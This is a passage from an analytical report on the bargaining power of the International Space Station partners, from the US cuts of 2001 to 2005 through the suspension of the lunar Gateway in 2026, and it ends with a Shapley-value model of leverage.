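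Withholding propulsion was a poor threat because Russia's own modules and cosmonauts were part of the same station. Russia could in principle have detached its segment, but that would have been difficult, and it would have lost the electricity supplied by the American segment. The other partners could not have replaced Russian propulsion at short notice. Northrop Grumman offered its Cygnus cargo ship as a partial substitute, and a Cygnus raised the station's orbit in June 2022. SpaceX's Dragon has done the same since 2024.

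In July 2022 Rogozin's successor, Yury Borisov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but NASA had received no formal notice. Such a notice would have been alarming because Russia, unlike Canada, has no duty to leave its equipment usable by the Americans if it withdraws. By September, however, Borisov thought it very likely that Russia would stay until 2028, because restarting crewed flights after a long break would be hard.

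The two agencies had meanwhile agreed to exchange seats. Since the autumn of 2022, Americans have flown on Soyuz and Russians on Crew Dragon, with no payment on either side, so that both countries would still have someone aboard if one ship were grounded. Russia's transport is still useful to NASA, but Russia no longer has a monopoly, so it now receives a seat in exchange for each one it provides instead of the more than US$80 million it once charged.

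### Russia's commitment and the station's end

Russia has committed to the station until 2028, and the other four partners until 2030. NASA plans to stop using the station at the end of 2030 and bring it down over a remote part of the South Pacific in early 2031. It had expected to use Russian Progress ships for this, but in 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to US$843 million to build a special vehicle.

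The two-year difference matters because Russia intends to start assembling its own station in 2028, partly from modules now attached to the international one. If Russia removed them before 2031, the remaining partners would have to find another way to steer the station and keep it in orbit. American cargo ships can now do some of that work but have not yet had to do all of it.

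## American cuts to the station from 2001 to 2005 and the partners' response

The United States cut back the station twice in the early 2000s, after the junior partners had paid for much of their hardware. In 2001 it stopped work on the living module and the rescue vehicle that would have allowed a crew of seven. In 2004 it decided to retire the Shuttle, the only vehicle that could carry Columbus and Kibo into orbit. The partners protested the first decision and waited until 2009 for a larger crew. After the second, NASA kept both laboratories in its plans but cut the number of planned Shuttle flights to the station from 28 to 16.

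### A crew of three

Early in 2001 NASA told the new George W. Bush administration that the station would cost about US$4 billion more than planned over the next five years. By June the estimated overrun was US$4.8 billion. That would have raised the cost of construction to about US$30 billion, some US$5 billion above a limit Congress had set by law, according to Smith's *Space Stations* (2002), a briefing for Congress.

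To stay within the limit, the administration cancelled a propulsion module and indefinitely postponed the habitation module, the rescue vehicle and Node 3, the connecting module later named Tranquility. NASA and ESA's 1998 memorandum had listed the habitation module and the rescue vehicle among the American commitments, alongside NASA's own laboratory.

The House Science Committee (2001) set out three principles behind the cuts: the station would always have people aboard, its research would be better than any done before in orbit, and it would accommodate the partners' elements. The third principle protected the Columbus and Kibo modules but did not provide crew to work in them.

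Operating and maintaining the station took about two and a half people, so a crew of three left half of one person's time, about 20 hours a week, for all the partners' research. The table divides those 20 hours according to the partners' shares. The last column assumes that a crew of seven would also have needed two and a half people to run the station, leaving 180 hours a week for research.

| Partner | Share | Research time a week, crew of three | Research time a week, crew of seven |
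|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 15 hours 20 minutes | 138 hours |
| Japan | 12.8% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 23 hours |
| Europe | 8.3% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 15 hours |
| Canada | 2.3% | 28 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

These figures are high in both columns because they leave no time for Russia. A larger station would also have needed more upkeep, so the ninefold difference is an upper estimate. The figures for a crew of three still match those the partners used in public. Flight International reported 100 minutes a week for Europe and 30 for Canada, and Japan's space agency expected 2.6 hours.

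According to figures Smith collected, by the autumn of 2001 the three partners had spent about US$8.2 billion of the US$10.9 billion they expected the station to cost them. Canada had spent just over US$1 billion and, at 28 minutes a week, would have had about 24 hours of research time a year.

The percentages stayed the same, and NASA could not change them even as chair of the station's top board. But the United States could shrink the total that the partners were dividing, and the percentages did not protect the other partners from that. The United States lost far more research hours than anyone else, but it had chosen that loss to save money.

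### What the partners did about it

Canada's diplomats raised the matter in Washington in late October 2001 and followed up with a formal note on 31 October. SpaceRef's *Diplomatic Note (and Speaking Notes) from the Canadian Government* (2001) reproduces both texts. Canada invoked Article 23.2 of the treaty to ask for a meeting of all partner governments. It argued that the United States could not change its contribution without renegotiating the agreements, and it called the effect on Canadian astronauts unacceptable. Canada expected a six-month stay every 11 years instead of a three-month stay every three years. That would have cut its time aboard by nearly half and its flights by almost three-quarters. Part of the change came from a plan to lengthen each stay so that NASA could fly the Shuttle less often.

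Canada also wanted to keep the amount of research time its share had originally implied and to pay less towards the common operating costs. Both requests addressed the weakness of a percentage share, which does not guarantee a fixed amount of research time, but the treaty offered little support for keeping the original amount.

Europe's letter followed on 2 November. In it, Herbert Diehl, a German official who chaired the committee of European governments in the station programme, told the State Department that nothing in the agreements allowed a partner to cancel a listed item on its own. He asked whether the Americans were already making design changes that Article 23.3 required them to report, and wanted an answer before ESA's ministers met on 14 November to vote on funding for the station. He also wanted crew time to be based on seven astronauts. SpaceRef's *Letters from ESA to the House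 Science Committee Chair* (2001) includes the text.

The partners had a reasonable legal case. The president had proposed the cut himself, which was hard to reconcile with the treaty's promise of "best efforts" to find the money. But no partner could take the dispute to arbitration unless the United States agreed.

ESA and Canada also tried to influence the American debate. Their letters came out at a House hearing on 7 November, according to *International partners concerned about NASA's role in ISS* (2001). Canada had been an observer on an independent task force reviewing the station's costs, with one chance to present its views. But the task force had to work within the administration's budget and did not examine the partners' proposals. These included a larger European role in the rescue vehicle and a barter with Italy for living space. House Science Committee staff noted that every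 proposal needed NASA money that was not in the budget.

Congress gave the rescue vehicle little help. The House voted a conditional US$275 million for it, but the final law omitted that money and required NASA to spend US$40 million on a test craft (Smith 2001, *Space Stations*).

The partners then held back their own funding or planned to cut it. ESA's ministers approved Europe's full contribution in November but withheld 60% of it until NASA confirmed that it would honour the agreements. Flight International reported that ESA was threatening to leave. According to *News briefs* (2002), the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported in June 2002 that Japan planned to cut its station operations budget by a third, to ¥40 billion a year, and halve its cargo deliveries to six tons a year.

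Europe's decision gave it some leverage because NASA had just cancelled its own propulsion module and was counting on Europe's ATV cargo ship to reduce its dependence on Russian engines. But ESA had already spent more than three-quarters of its expected total, and leaving would have wasted most of that money. Japan's cut was easier to carry out, and was mainly a way to pay less for a service that had lost value, rather than a threat.

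The American position softened a little. In June 2002 the agency heads reaffirmed their commitment to the station, although the United States still would not promise a larger crew. According to Smith's *Space Stations* (2006), the administration asked that November to move US$706 million into the station programme over four years. Only US$46 million of this was to keep open the option of a crew larger than three. The partners' pressure may have helped, but American scientists had been complaining too. A NASA review had advised the agency to stop calling the programme scientific if the station never grew beyond the reduced version.

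In December 2002 the partners agreed to choose a final design within a year. The loss of Columbia in February 2003 disrupted that timetable and reduced the crew to two.

### How the crew reached six

The habitation module and the American rescue vehicle never flew. The partners got their larger crew by keeping two Russian Soyuz capsules at the station, each able to bring three people home. Smith had described this option in 2002, but an American law meant to stop Russia from helping Iran with weapons barred NASA from most payments to Russia for the station.

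That became urgent when Russia's duty to supply free crew transport and lifeboats ran out. The last Soyuz under that arrangement was due to return in April 2006. Congress changed the law in late 2005 to let NASA buy Soyuz services until the start of 2012. The partners had already scheduled a permanent crew of six for January 2009, and their agency heads confirmed the plan in March 2006, SpaceNews reported.

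The crew reached six in May 2009, when a second Soyuz brought Canada's Robert Thirsk, Belgium's Frank De Winne and a Russian commander. With Koichi Wakata of Japan already aboard, all five agencies had someone on the station at once for the first time. A crew of seven became normal only in late 2020, with SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

The partners had kept asking for a larger crew, which their new laboratories needed. But the crew grew only after NASA could legally pay for a substitute that was already flying. Nothing suggests that ESA's frozen money or Canada's note forced NASA to restore what it had cancelled.

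The small crew harmed Europe and Japan less than the launch delays did. Columbus spent about 15 months in orbit before the crew grew, and Kibo's main laboratory spent about a year. But Canada, whose rights had begun in 2001, waited eight years for its first long stay.

### The last Shuttle flights

When President Bush announced in January 2004 that the Shuttle would retire, he also promised to finish the station and meet America's obligations to its partners. He did not explain how NASA would do both by 2010. In January 2005 NASA told the partners that it planned 28 more Shuttle flights. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, soon decided that NASA could not fly that many.

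At the Paris Air Show in June, Griffin said NASA intended to launch Columbus and "all the international partner modules", and that it took its obligations seriously, according to AFP's *Space Station Faces Construction Program Overhaul, Says NASA Chief* (2005). Nine days later, *No promise of space station completion* (2005) reported that he could not be sure which pieces would stay on the ground, so the partners had no guarantee that their modules would fly.

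| Plan | Shuttle flights to the station | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 28 | About ten flights for supplies and research |
| October 2005 | 18 | Most supply and research flights dropped, along with the Japanese centrifuge and a Russian power platform |
| March 2006 | 16 | Columbus and Kibo moved earlier, most research postponed |

The 16 flights did not include two held in reserve, so the last cut was smaller than it looks. *Revised NASA Shuttle Plan Includes Most Station Hardware* (Berger, 2005) reported that NASA worked out the October plan in an internal study and briefed the partners afterwards.

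NASA chose to concentrate on assembling the station and postpone most of the research. Griffin said at a news conference in March 2006 that the alternative, using the station heavily while building it, risked never finishing it (SpaceRef, *Transcript of Heads of Agency ISS News Conference, NASA KSC*, 2006). The agency heads endorsed the plan, which put Columbus on the seventh flight and Kibo on the eighth, ninth and twelfth.

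NASA had proposed delaying Kibo until the station had all four of its large sets of solar panels, because the laboratory would use a lot of electricity. Tetsuro Yokoyama, Japan's station manager, recalls in JAXA's *Kibo* that Japan "persistently negotiated" for an earlier date. Engineers found a way to supply the main laboratory with power, and it flew before the last panels.

This is one of the clearer cases of a junior partner changing an American decision. Japan had a finished laboratory, an agreed right to a launch and a technical argument that turned out to be correct, and it did not threaten to withhold anything. The change was also a small one for NASA, since it altered the order of the flights but not their number.

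| Laboratory | Launch |
|---|---|
| Columbus | February 2008 |
| Kibo, storage module | March 2008 |
| Kibo, main laboratory and arm | May 2008 |
| Kibo, outside platform | July 2009 |

### Why NASA launched the laboratories

NASA publicly cited its obligations to partners as a reason to keep flying the Shuttle. When it presented its 2007 budget, it said it would finish the station and meet its commitments to partners with the minimum number of flights. However, officials had good reason to mention allies in public, and there were other motives for keeping the Shuttle flying.

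The treaty cannot be the whole explanation, because it also covered the habitation module and the rescue vehicle. The United States was evidently more willing to break a promise about its own hardware than to leave a partner's finished hardware on the ground. NASA dropped hardware it had promised to build itself and a centrifuge it would have owned, but it launched the laboratories that Europe and Japan owned. The Russian power platform was an exception, and NASA agreed to make up for it by supplying the Russian segment with American electricity until 2015.

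NASA's concern for its reputation probably explains much of that difference. It hoped to attract partners for its return to the Moon, and leaving two laboratories unused in a Florida hangar would have hurt its standing with them. It had already done some harm by cancelling the rescue vehicle without consulting its partners, which The Space Review's *Does NASA have an international future?* cites as a dangerous precedent.

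Congress favoured finishing the station as well. In 2005 it made the station a national laboratory and ordered NASA to keep some research there that was unrelated to the Moon or Mars. The chair of the Senate's space subcommittee strongly supported using the station for science. But Congress did not support everything the partners had been promised. In 2001 it had refused to pay for the rescue vehicle.

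America's wish to use the new laboratories itself was a weaker motive. NASA would get nearly half the research space in each, but it already had a laboratory in orbit and lacked the money to use it fully. SpaceNews reported that Griffin was cutting station research to help pay for other priorities. NASA also planned at the time to stop using the station in 2016.

Columbus and Kibo probably flew mainly because the United States had treaty obligations to its partners and a reputation to protect. The partners had little leverage, since NASA could have run the station without either laboratory. Their standing was enough to get the laboratories launched, but not to get the supply and research flights that would have let them make full use of the station sooner.

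### Late returns and early gains

In a 2004 report, Jacobs and See of NASA found that the order of assembly meant Europe and Japan would see a return on their investment only late in the programme, and that each delay pushed it back further. European and Japanese governments had approved the money expecting scientific results, publicity and astronaut flights by certain dates, but once in the programme they had little control over whether they got them. The wait caused "considerable friction", complicated the assembly plan and led the partners to renegotiate some agreements.

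Jacobs and See advised NASA to schedule important milestones for each partner as early as possible and to plan "wins" for all of them in the first stages. They expected this to keep partners motivated and make them more cooperative. Early milestones would also have left each partner with less to lose from a later American cut, because it would already have received some of the benefit.

Hardware limits how far a programme can follow that advice. Columbus and Kibo depended on other parts of the station, so neither could have been launched first. NASA could instead have offered Europe and Japan early research time in the American laboratory, or long stays for their astronauts before their own modules arrived. Thomas Reiter, who in 2006 became the first ESA astronaut to make a long stay on the station, took a place that ESA had obtained from Russia.

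## The lunar Gateway and its suspension in 2026

Canada, Europe and Japan later made a similar deal over Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon. They would build parts of it in return for astronaut flights. NASA suspended the project on 24 March 2026, before any part had been launched. Eight days later, the Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen left for the Moon on a flight that Canada had earned by agreeing to build Gateway's robotic arm.

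### What each partner offered

Gateway was to be a stopping point on the way to the lunar surface. Astronauts would arrive in Orion, transfer to a lander and later return to Gateway. Crews could stay for about three months, according to *NASA Convening Artemis International Partners Next Week* (2026). Between visits the station would run automatically or under control from Earth.

Canada was the first partner to join, in February 2019. It offered Canadarm3, a robotic system to maintain the outside of a station that would often have no crew. Europe offered a living module called I-Hab, a communications system called Lunar Link, and Lunar View, a refuelling and cargo module with windows. Japan would provide life support and batteries, and fly cargo. NASA had once hoped Russia would build the airlock, but the United Arab Emirates took on that job after Russia invaded Ukraine.

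NASA kept responsibility for the parts that Gateway needed first, the power and propulsion module and the first living quarters. Under the agreement that NASA and the Canadian Space Agency signed in November 2020, Gateway was to be ready for a crew in 2024 and to receive its Canadian arm, Canadarm3, in 2026. Canadarm3, unlike Canadarm2, was therefore not on the programme's critical path.

NASA promised Canada two flights, one on Artemis II and one to Gateway. Europe was to have three flights to Gateway, and Japan one. Canada would also operate Canadarm3 from its own control centre and chair the forum that coordinated Gateway's external robotics. The Canadian Space Agency expected the Canadarm3 project to create or maintain more than 1,000 jobs over ten years (*Canada begins detailed design, construction and testing of Canadarm3 for Gateway*, 2024).

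### Weaker terms than the station's

The Canadian agreement treats Gateway as an addition to the International Space Station, so most of the 1998 treaty applies to it, including the rules on consultation. But the agreement leaves out the treaty's article on rights of use and most of the article on funding. Canada therefore had no Gateway equivalent of its 2.3% share on the station. NASA would manage power, crew time and other resources as a single pool, and a forum chaired by NASA would plan how the partners used them.

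| Issue | Space station, 1998 | Canada's Gateway agreement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the station | Fixed share of 2.3% | No fixed share of the common pool |
| Astronauts | Continuing share of crew places | Two flights, with more possible by later agreement |
| Duty to find the money | "Best efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Partner objects to a decision by NASA's chair | May leave its own element unchanged during consultations | The same, except for safety, real-time operations or serious harm to other partners |
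| Canada withdraws | Must leave the arm usable, with "adequate compensation" if it transfers ownership | Must hand over what the programme needs, in its current condition, with "appropriate recognition" |
| United States withdraws | A year's notice, then talks on terms | A year's notice, then talks, and an attempt to limit the harm to Canada |

The agreement also covers a partner that stays in but changes its part in Gateway so much that the other cannot do its job. The two must then consult, and the partner making the change must give "appropriate recognition" to work the other has already done. This clause best fits a pause, since NASA did not describe its decision as a termination, which would have required a year's notice.

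The clause gave Canada little protection. It does not require NASA to consult before it decides, and it does not define "appropriate recognition". If Canada had spent C$500 million on an arm for a station that NASA no longer wanted, it could have asked for money, but NASA could have offered to consider the arm for another project and argued that this was recognition enough. Any disagreement would have gone to the heads of the agencies and then to the procedures of the 1998 treaty, under which neither side can force the other into arbitration.

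A NASA official chairing a board could not have cancelled Canada's flights by overruling Canada, because board decisions cannot change a partner's commitments without its consent. But NASA could stop building its own part of Gateway, as the United States did with the living module it dropped in 2001, and that left the flight to Gateway without a destination.

### What the partners knew beforehand

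The partners had known since 2025 that Gateway was in danger. In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed cancelling it, and Congress responded by providing US$2.6 billion to keep it going. On 27 February 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, reorganised the Artemis flights without saying what would happen to Gateway.

NASA continued to offer public reassurances about Gateway until shortly before the suspension. On 18 March Lori Glaze, its acting head of exploration, told a scientific conference that NASA was continuing with Gateway and still working with its partners. The next day Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, said that NASA would present its new plans to the partners in Washington the following week. He added that he could not comment on a proposal he had not seen.

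Isaacman announced the pause at that event and said it "should not really surprise anyone" (Hallam, 2026, *NASA plans moon base instead of orbital lunar station*). But it did surprise some of the companies building Gateway. Airbus, which was supplying a power system for NASA's living quarters, formally learned of the pause from the presentation (Payload, *With Artemis Changes, Europe is Left Holding the Bag*). The Canadians building the arm found out when everyone else did (Reevely, 2026, *Canada's space industry faces its moment of truth*).

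It is less clear what the space agencies knew. The Space Review's *After Gateway* (2026) says that the European, Japanese and Canadian agencies learned of the decision when the public did. That may be too strong, because NASA could have briefed the agencies' leaders privately that week, and they might not have told contractors. But Aschbacher had not seen the plan five days earlier, so ESA had very little time to influence it. The Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA’s Gateway partnerships in the face of ‘Ignition’* (2026) also found that the decision apparently caught some partners off guard, despite NASA's "no surprises" policy.

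### Why NASA changed its plan

NASA wanted to spend its money on the lunar surface. It expects a base near the Moon's south pole to cost about US$20 billion over seven years, with up to 30 robotic landings starting in 2027, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). Isaacman said NASA had enough money overall and was choosing where to concentrate it. He also mentioned hardware and schedule problems. China hopes to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, and Gateway would have done little to help the United States return there first.

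The technical case for the change was fairly strong. Gateway's first module was due to reach lunar orbit in 2023 but was still on the ground in 2026. NASA had already planned the first landing without Gateway, with Orion docking directly to the lander. Later landings would have used Gateway partly because Orion could not reach a low lunar orbit and return, a limitation NASA is now trying to reduce.

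Gateway's political value is missing from these arguments. It was the only part of Artemis to which all the main partners contributed, and each had an agreed role. On the Moon they would have to negotiate their roles again, with NASA setting the requirements.

"Pause" probably understates what happened. NASA plans to use Gateway's power and propulsion module on a nuclear-powered mission to Mars in 2028. If it does, it would have to build another module to resume Gateway.

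When NASA cut Shuttle flights in 2005, it still kept Columbus and Kibo, but it already had a half-built station in orbit to attach them to. In 2026 NASA had nothing in lunar orbit, and Europe was still designing I-Hab. Leaving the partners' hardware on the ground was therefore cheaper and less embarrassing for NASA than it would have been in 2005.

### The hardware and the money

Estimates of the partners' losses vary widely. Payload puts the cost of the European projects at hundreds of millions of euros. The Space Review values the European, Japanese and Canadian hardware together at up to US$3–4 billion, but gives no breakdown. *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future* (Boucher, 2026) puts Canada's stake in Gateway and the arm at C$1.68 billion. Some of the work may still be useful, so these figures don't measure waste.

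Isaacman promised to reuse equipment and partners' commitments on the lunar surface where possible. That is easier for electronics and docking equipment than for whole modules. Engineers designed Canadarm3 to work in weightlessness, where its motors only have to start and stop a load. On the Moon, its joints would also have to hold the load up, and the arm would have to cope with dust. A one-tonne load there weighs about as much as 165 kilograms does on Earth. A living module designed to float in space would need supports and a way to land.

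ESA announced plans for all three of its contributions after its Council met in June. European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency's Gateway Contributions* reports that work on I-Hab will continue up to the critical design review, the last major check on the design. This keeps the engineering team together, gives Europe a finished design and postpones the question of where the module would go. Aschbacher's public tone had hardened by then. Jones (2026), in *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*, reports that he described Europe's choice as "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?"

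The Emirati space centre responsible for the airlock pledged to support the new plan. Japan had already said in May 2025 that it would align its contributions with NASA's preferences if American priorities changed.

Canada kept its contractor, MDA Space, at work on Canadarm3. The day after the announcement, the company said it would carry on and that the technology might find other buyers, according to Reevely (2026) in *NASA halts Lunar Gateway space station*. In August, Canada announced that its investment would go towards "future logistics activities on the lunar surface", as Payload's *MDA Space Will 'Repurpose' Canadarm3 For Lunar Surface* reports. *Canadian Space Agency confirms continuation of Canadarm3 space robotics program* (2026) adds that new projects in low Earth orbit are also possible.

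MDA's C$1 billion contract did not change. According to Darth Sahara's report on a Russian technology site, *Роботизированная рука Canadarm3 не полетит на окололунную станцию Gateway* (2026), the company's robotics division earned C$99.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, 13% more than a year earlier. Because Canada was paying its own industry and not NASA, the jobs and expertise survived the pause. But Canada no longer had a settled use for the arm, or a second flight in exchange for it.

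The August announcement resolved neither question. On 10 November Boucher reported that Canada was still considering the arm's future. A few days earlier the government had appointed Alex MacDonald, formerly NASA's chief economist, as president of the Canadian Space Agency (Boucher, 2026, *Alex MacDonald appointed Canadian Space Agency president*). MacDonald should know how NASA weighs such offers.

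### The promised flights

On Artemis II, Hansen became the first person from outside the United States to fly around the Moon, and the crew travelled farther from Earth than anyone before them. Canada had not yet delivered the arm it was providing in exchange for his seat. NASA had promised the seat on a particular mission that did not need Gateway, so the pause in Gateway did not affect it.

| Partner | Contribution | Promised in return | Position in late 2026 |
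|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadarm3 | A place on Artemis II | Hansen flew in April |
| Canada | Canadarm3 | One flight to Gateway | No destination |
| Europe | Gateway modules and Orion service modules | Three flights to Gateway | ESA seeking surface flights instead |
| Japan | Life support, batteries and cargo for Gateway | One flight to Gateway | No destination |
| Japan | Pressurised lunar rover | Two landings | Not yet flown, but the rover suits the new plan |
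| Italy, separately | Habitat for the Moon base | Two landings | Announced in September 2026, not yet flown |

Canada's early flight supports Jacobs and See's advice to give partners some of their benefits early. Europe's three flights were all to Gateway, so its suspension left ESA without an agreed destination for any of them. Aschbacher said in April that he would have to negotiate with Isaacman over using those seats on missions to the lunar surface, according to SpaceWar's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*.

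*ESA Seeks European Footprints On The Moon After Artemis III* (2026) reports that in June Aschbacher called Luca Parmitano's place on Artemis III a great honour, but said ESA had "to really start again" on astronaut flights generally.

ESA may find Moon landings expensive. Italy's habitat works out at more than US$2.5 billion for each of the two landings Italy gets in return. This is only a rough guide to the price, since the habitat also gives Italian industry work and Italy a lasting part in the base. But it suggests that NASA will not simply give ESA a Moon landing in place of a visit to an orbiting station.

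Japan lost less than Europe because it had made two separate bargains. One promised it a flight to Gateway, which is now suspended. Under the other, Japan would supply a rover in which astronauts can live for long periods without spacesuits, and a permanent base needs such a vehicle more than occasional landings would. In exchange, the United States agreed to land two Japanese astronauts on the Moon, one of whom would be the first non-American to reach the surface under Artemis. Neither Japan nor Italy can receive what it was promised before NASA's own first landing, which NASA hopes to make in 2028, and both still depend on NASA keeping to its new plan.

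### A lunar programme run by middle powers

A proposal in The Space Review argues that the partners should stop accepting this dependence. It suggests that the European, Japanese and Canadian agencies join those of India, South Korea and Australia to build their own station at the lunar south pole. A binding treaty would create an organisation with its own legal personality. Each of the six members would have one vote, however much it paid, so no single government could redirect the programme.

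The members would first set up equipment in lunar orbit between 2027 and 2032. Robots would establish a base on the surface by 2038, and crews would follow. The proposal estimates the cost up to the first crewed operations at US$20–30 billion. Members would receive credit for the Gateway hardware they had already paid for, so that ESA could present the plan at home as a way to recover an investment rather than a request for more money.

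The argument has some merit. Canada, Europe and Japan together have considerable experience with living quarters, robotics and cargo ships. India has landed a spacecraft near the Moon's south pole for about US$75 million. Several of the six agencies already work together on lunar missions, and according to the proposal they need only a common organisation.

The credit for old hardware is the least convincing part of the plan. Even at the proposal's own valuation, the Gateway equipment is worth between a tenth and a fifth of the total cost. Credit for past spending also provides no money to pay engineers next year. According to the proposal, I-Hab would need minimal redesign for the surface, but Payload describes such reuse as a "nonstarter" for some elements built for weightlessness.

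Transporting crews is a larger problem. The proposed contributions include rockets, a cargo lander and a habitat, but no spacecraft to take people to the Moon or lander to put them on the surface. The members would have to develop both or obtain them from the United States or China. An outside supplier could then decide whether the members' crews reached their own base, as Russia could for the International Space Station after the Shuttle retired.

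Reusing the hardware also raises a legal difficulty. When NASA marks technical data as export-controlled, its agreement with Canada allows Canada to use the data only for Gateway and requires Canada to return or dispose of it when the work ends. If the design of Canadarm3 relies on such data, Canada would probably need American permission to use the arm in a rival programme. The proposal argues that its members could cooperate with American and Chinese programmes on equal terms, which could make that permission harder to get.

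Equal votes would stop one government from ending the programme, but they would not make the others pay for it. ESA would probably pay a large part of the cost, and five smaller contributors could outvote it. Europe lost its spaceplane and free-flying laboratory in the 1990s because its own governments would not pay for them. NASA has also promised landings to Japan and Italy, and they would be reluctant to risk these for a programme that would send no crews before 2038.

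The proposal asked ESA's June Council to approve a feasibility study. Since then, a plan for Europe itself has emerged. According to ESA (2026), the Council in October discussed Aschbacher's proposal for exploration in low Earth orbit, on the Moon and towards Mars, which combines more European autonomy with continued cooperation. Ministers will consider it in Rome on 15 December 2026. They can start some preparations within existing budgets, but the main decisions on programmes and money will wait until 2028.

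### Commercial stations after the International Space Station

The partners' shares of the International Space Station will end with the station, and no treaty gives them a place on any station that follows. *What Will International Partnerships Look Like Post-International Space Station?* (Johnson, 2025) describes a shift from agreements between governments to arrangements led by companies.

NASA's plans for replacing the International Space Station (ISS) changed during 2026. In March the agency doubted that companies could support complete stations. Dana Weigel, NASA's ISS manager, said there was little demand from tourists or manufacturers, and that no other government wanted to pay for long stays on an American station. NASA proposed to keep the ISS going, probably until the mid-2030s, and attach a new government-owned module to it. Companies would add their own modules, and the new section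 would later separate from the ISS. An extension would also have prolonged the partners' existing rights, though they would have had to commit to staying beyond 2030.

By October NASA was asking companies to design, build and operate a station themselves. Bids are due on 8 December, and NASA expects to award contracts worth up to US$34.1 billion in spring 2027, according to *NASA commercial space station proposal timeline set* (Boucher, 2026).

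Canada is well placed to sell equipment to these stations. Two proposed stations, Axiom Station and Starlab, have chosen Canadian robotics. But selling an arm earns a company money, while the 1998 treaty gave Canada crew time, research space and a seat on the board. Canada would have to negotiate any such rights separately, as Japan would for its planned module.

Weigel's remark about other governments is not very surprising, because the junior partners have mostly bartered hardware and services for their time in orbit. A private owner with investors and wages to pay has less use for a cargo flight or a connecting module than NASA had. NASA could buy time on a commercial station and barter some of it to its partners, who would then depend on both NASA's budget and the company's survival.

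In February 2026, ESA began studying a station led by Europe, with Japan and Canada as possible partners. I-Hab and Canadarm3 would suit such a station better than a base on the Moon, since both were designed for weightlessness. Europe still has no spacecraft of its own to carry a crew to the station. If its ministers do not decide on funding until 2028, Europe will have little chance of opening a station before the International Space Station is due to close at the end of 2030.

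## When an indispensable contribution gave leverage

Canada, Europe and Japan could not save Gateway by refusing to supply parts for it, because NASA no longer wanted it. Russia could charge more for Soyuz seats because NASA wanted to keep using the space station and had no other way to send crews there. The table compares these disputes with earlier ones. A part counts as needed if the United States could not have done what it wanted at the time without that part or a substitute.

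| Contribution and dispute | Needed? | Cost and time of a substitute | Operator | Delivered by then? | Exit terms | What the partner won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's arm, Canadian budget cuts of 1994 | Yes, for assembly | Several years, cost unknown | NASA and Canada | No | Leave the arm usable, with compensation for a transfer (1998 treaty) | Lower costs, astronaut flights |
| Canada's arm, crew cut of 2001 | Yes | Little delay, since NASA could run it | NASA and Canada | Yes | As above | No quick change in crew size |
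| Columbus and Kibo, American cuts of 2001–2005 | No | None needed | Europe and Japan | No | A year's notice, then talks | Both launches, but no quick change in crew size |
| Japan's centrifuge, 2005 | No | None needed | NASA, as future owner | No, partly built | Settled by agreement | Kibo's launches treated as paid for |
| Japan's cargo ship, extension of 2015 | Yes, for batteries | Adapting another ship, cost and time unknown | Japan | Earlier flights only | A year's notice, then talks | Promises of cooperation, no larger share |
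| Russian crew seats, 2011–2020 | Yes | US$8.5 billion for two ships, ten years | Russia | No, sold flight by flight | A year's notice, no duty to leave equipment usable | Much higher prices |
| Russian engines, sanctions of 2022 | Yes | American cargo ships could do part of the work | Russia | Yes, but they need regular fuel | As above | No end to sanctions |
| Europe's Orion module, proposal of 2025 to end Orion | Yes, while NASA flew Orion | Several years, cost unknown | NASA, with European support | Some modules | NASA owns delivered modules | Little say, though Congress kept Orion |
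| Gateway hardware, 2026 | No, once NASA dropped Gateway | None needed | Mainly the partners | No | For Canada, "appropriate recognition" of work done | Canada kept one flight |

Russia's gain from crew seats is the easiest to measure. NASA paid about US$3 billion for 48 seats on flights from 2011 to 2018. At the 2010 price, they would have cost about US$1.3 billion. Inflation and higher production costs explain part of the US$1.7 billion difference, so that figure is probably an upper estimate of what Russia gained from the Shuttle's retirement.

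Canada bargained twice with the same robotic arm. In 1994, when the arm was unfinished, Canada reduced its costs and gained flights. By October 2001 the arm had been in orbit for six months, and Canada's protest over the smaller crew brought no quick result. Having already delivered the arm probably weakened Canada's position, but the two requests also differed. NASA could take on some of Canada's running costs gradually, whereas a larger crew required new money for a station already billions of dollars over budget.

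### A simple model of the bargain

The Shapley value divides the gains from a joint project according to what each participant adds. With two participants, a partner's share is the average of what it adds if it joins first and what it adds if it joins second.

Suppose a project is worth 100 and needs both a leader and a partner. The partner adds nothing if it joins first, because it can do nothing alone, and 100 if it joins second, because it completes the project. Its average contribution across the two orders is 50, so each side gets 50.

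Now suppose the leader could replace the partner at a cost of 20. The leader could then get 80 alone, so the partner adds 0 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second. The partner gets the average, 10, and the leader gets 90, even though the partner's hardware is the same as before.

The partner's share is (s + p) / 2, where s is what the leader would lose by going on without the partner and p is what the partner would have if it walked away. The formula holds as long as the two sides do at least as well together as apart.

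| Situation | s | p | Partner gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Substitute costs 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Substitute costs 20, partner has another project worth 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| No substitute, but a breakdown would cost the partner 40 | 100 | −40 | 30 | 70 |
| Part delivered, leader may run it alone and owes compensation of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 |

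The cost of a substitute includes the losses caused by waiting for it. A replacement that costs 5 to build but delays the project enough to lose another 15 is as expensive as one that costs 20 and is ready at once. Much of Canada's bargaining power in 1994 came from the delay that replacing its contribution would have caused.

The third case resembles Europe's position in 1985, before it gave up its plans for a separate programme. The last resembles Canada's position after it had delivered the arm. Canada would have received whatever compensation the two governments agreed on, however much the station needed the arm, but it could still have bargained over the amount because the treaty set no figure.

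The model assumes that both sides know these values, can pay each other and will make any deal that leaves them both better off. It also assumes that neither is a better or more patient bargainer, so they split the gains evenly when each needs the other. According to a VoxEU account of the economist Oliver Hart's work, Hart tends to use solutions such as the Shapley value, but economists have no perfect model of bargaining.

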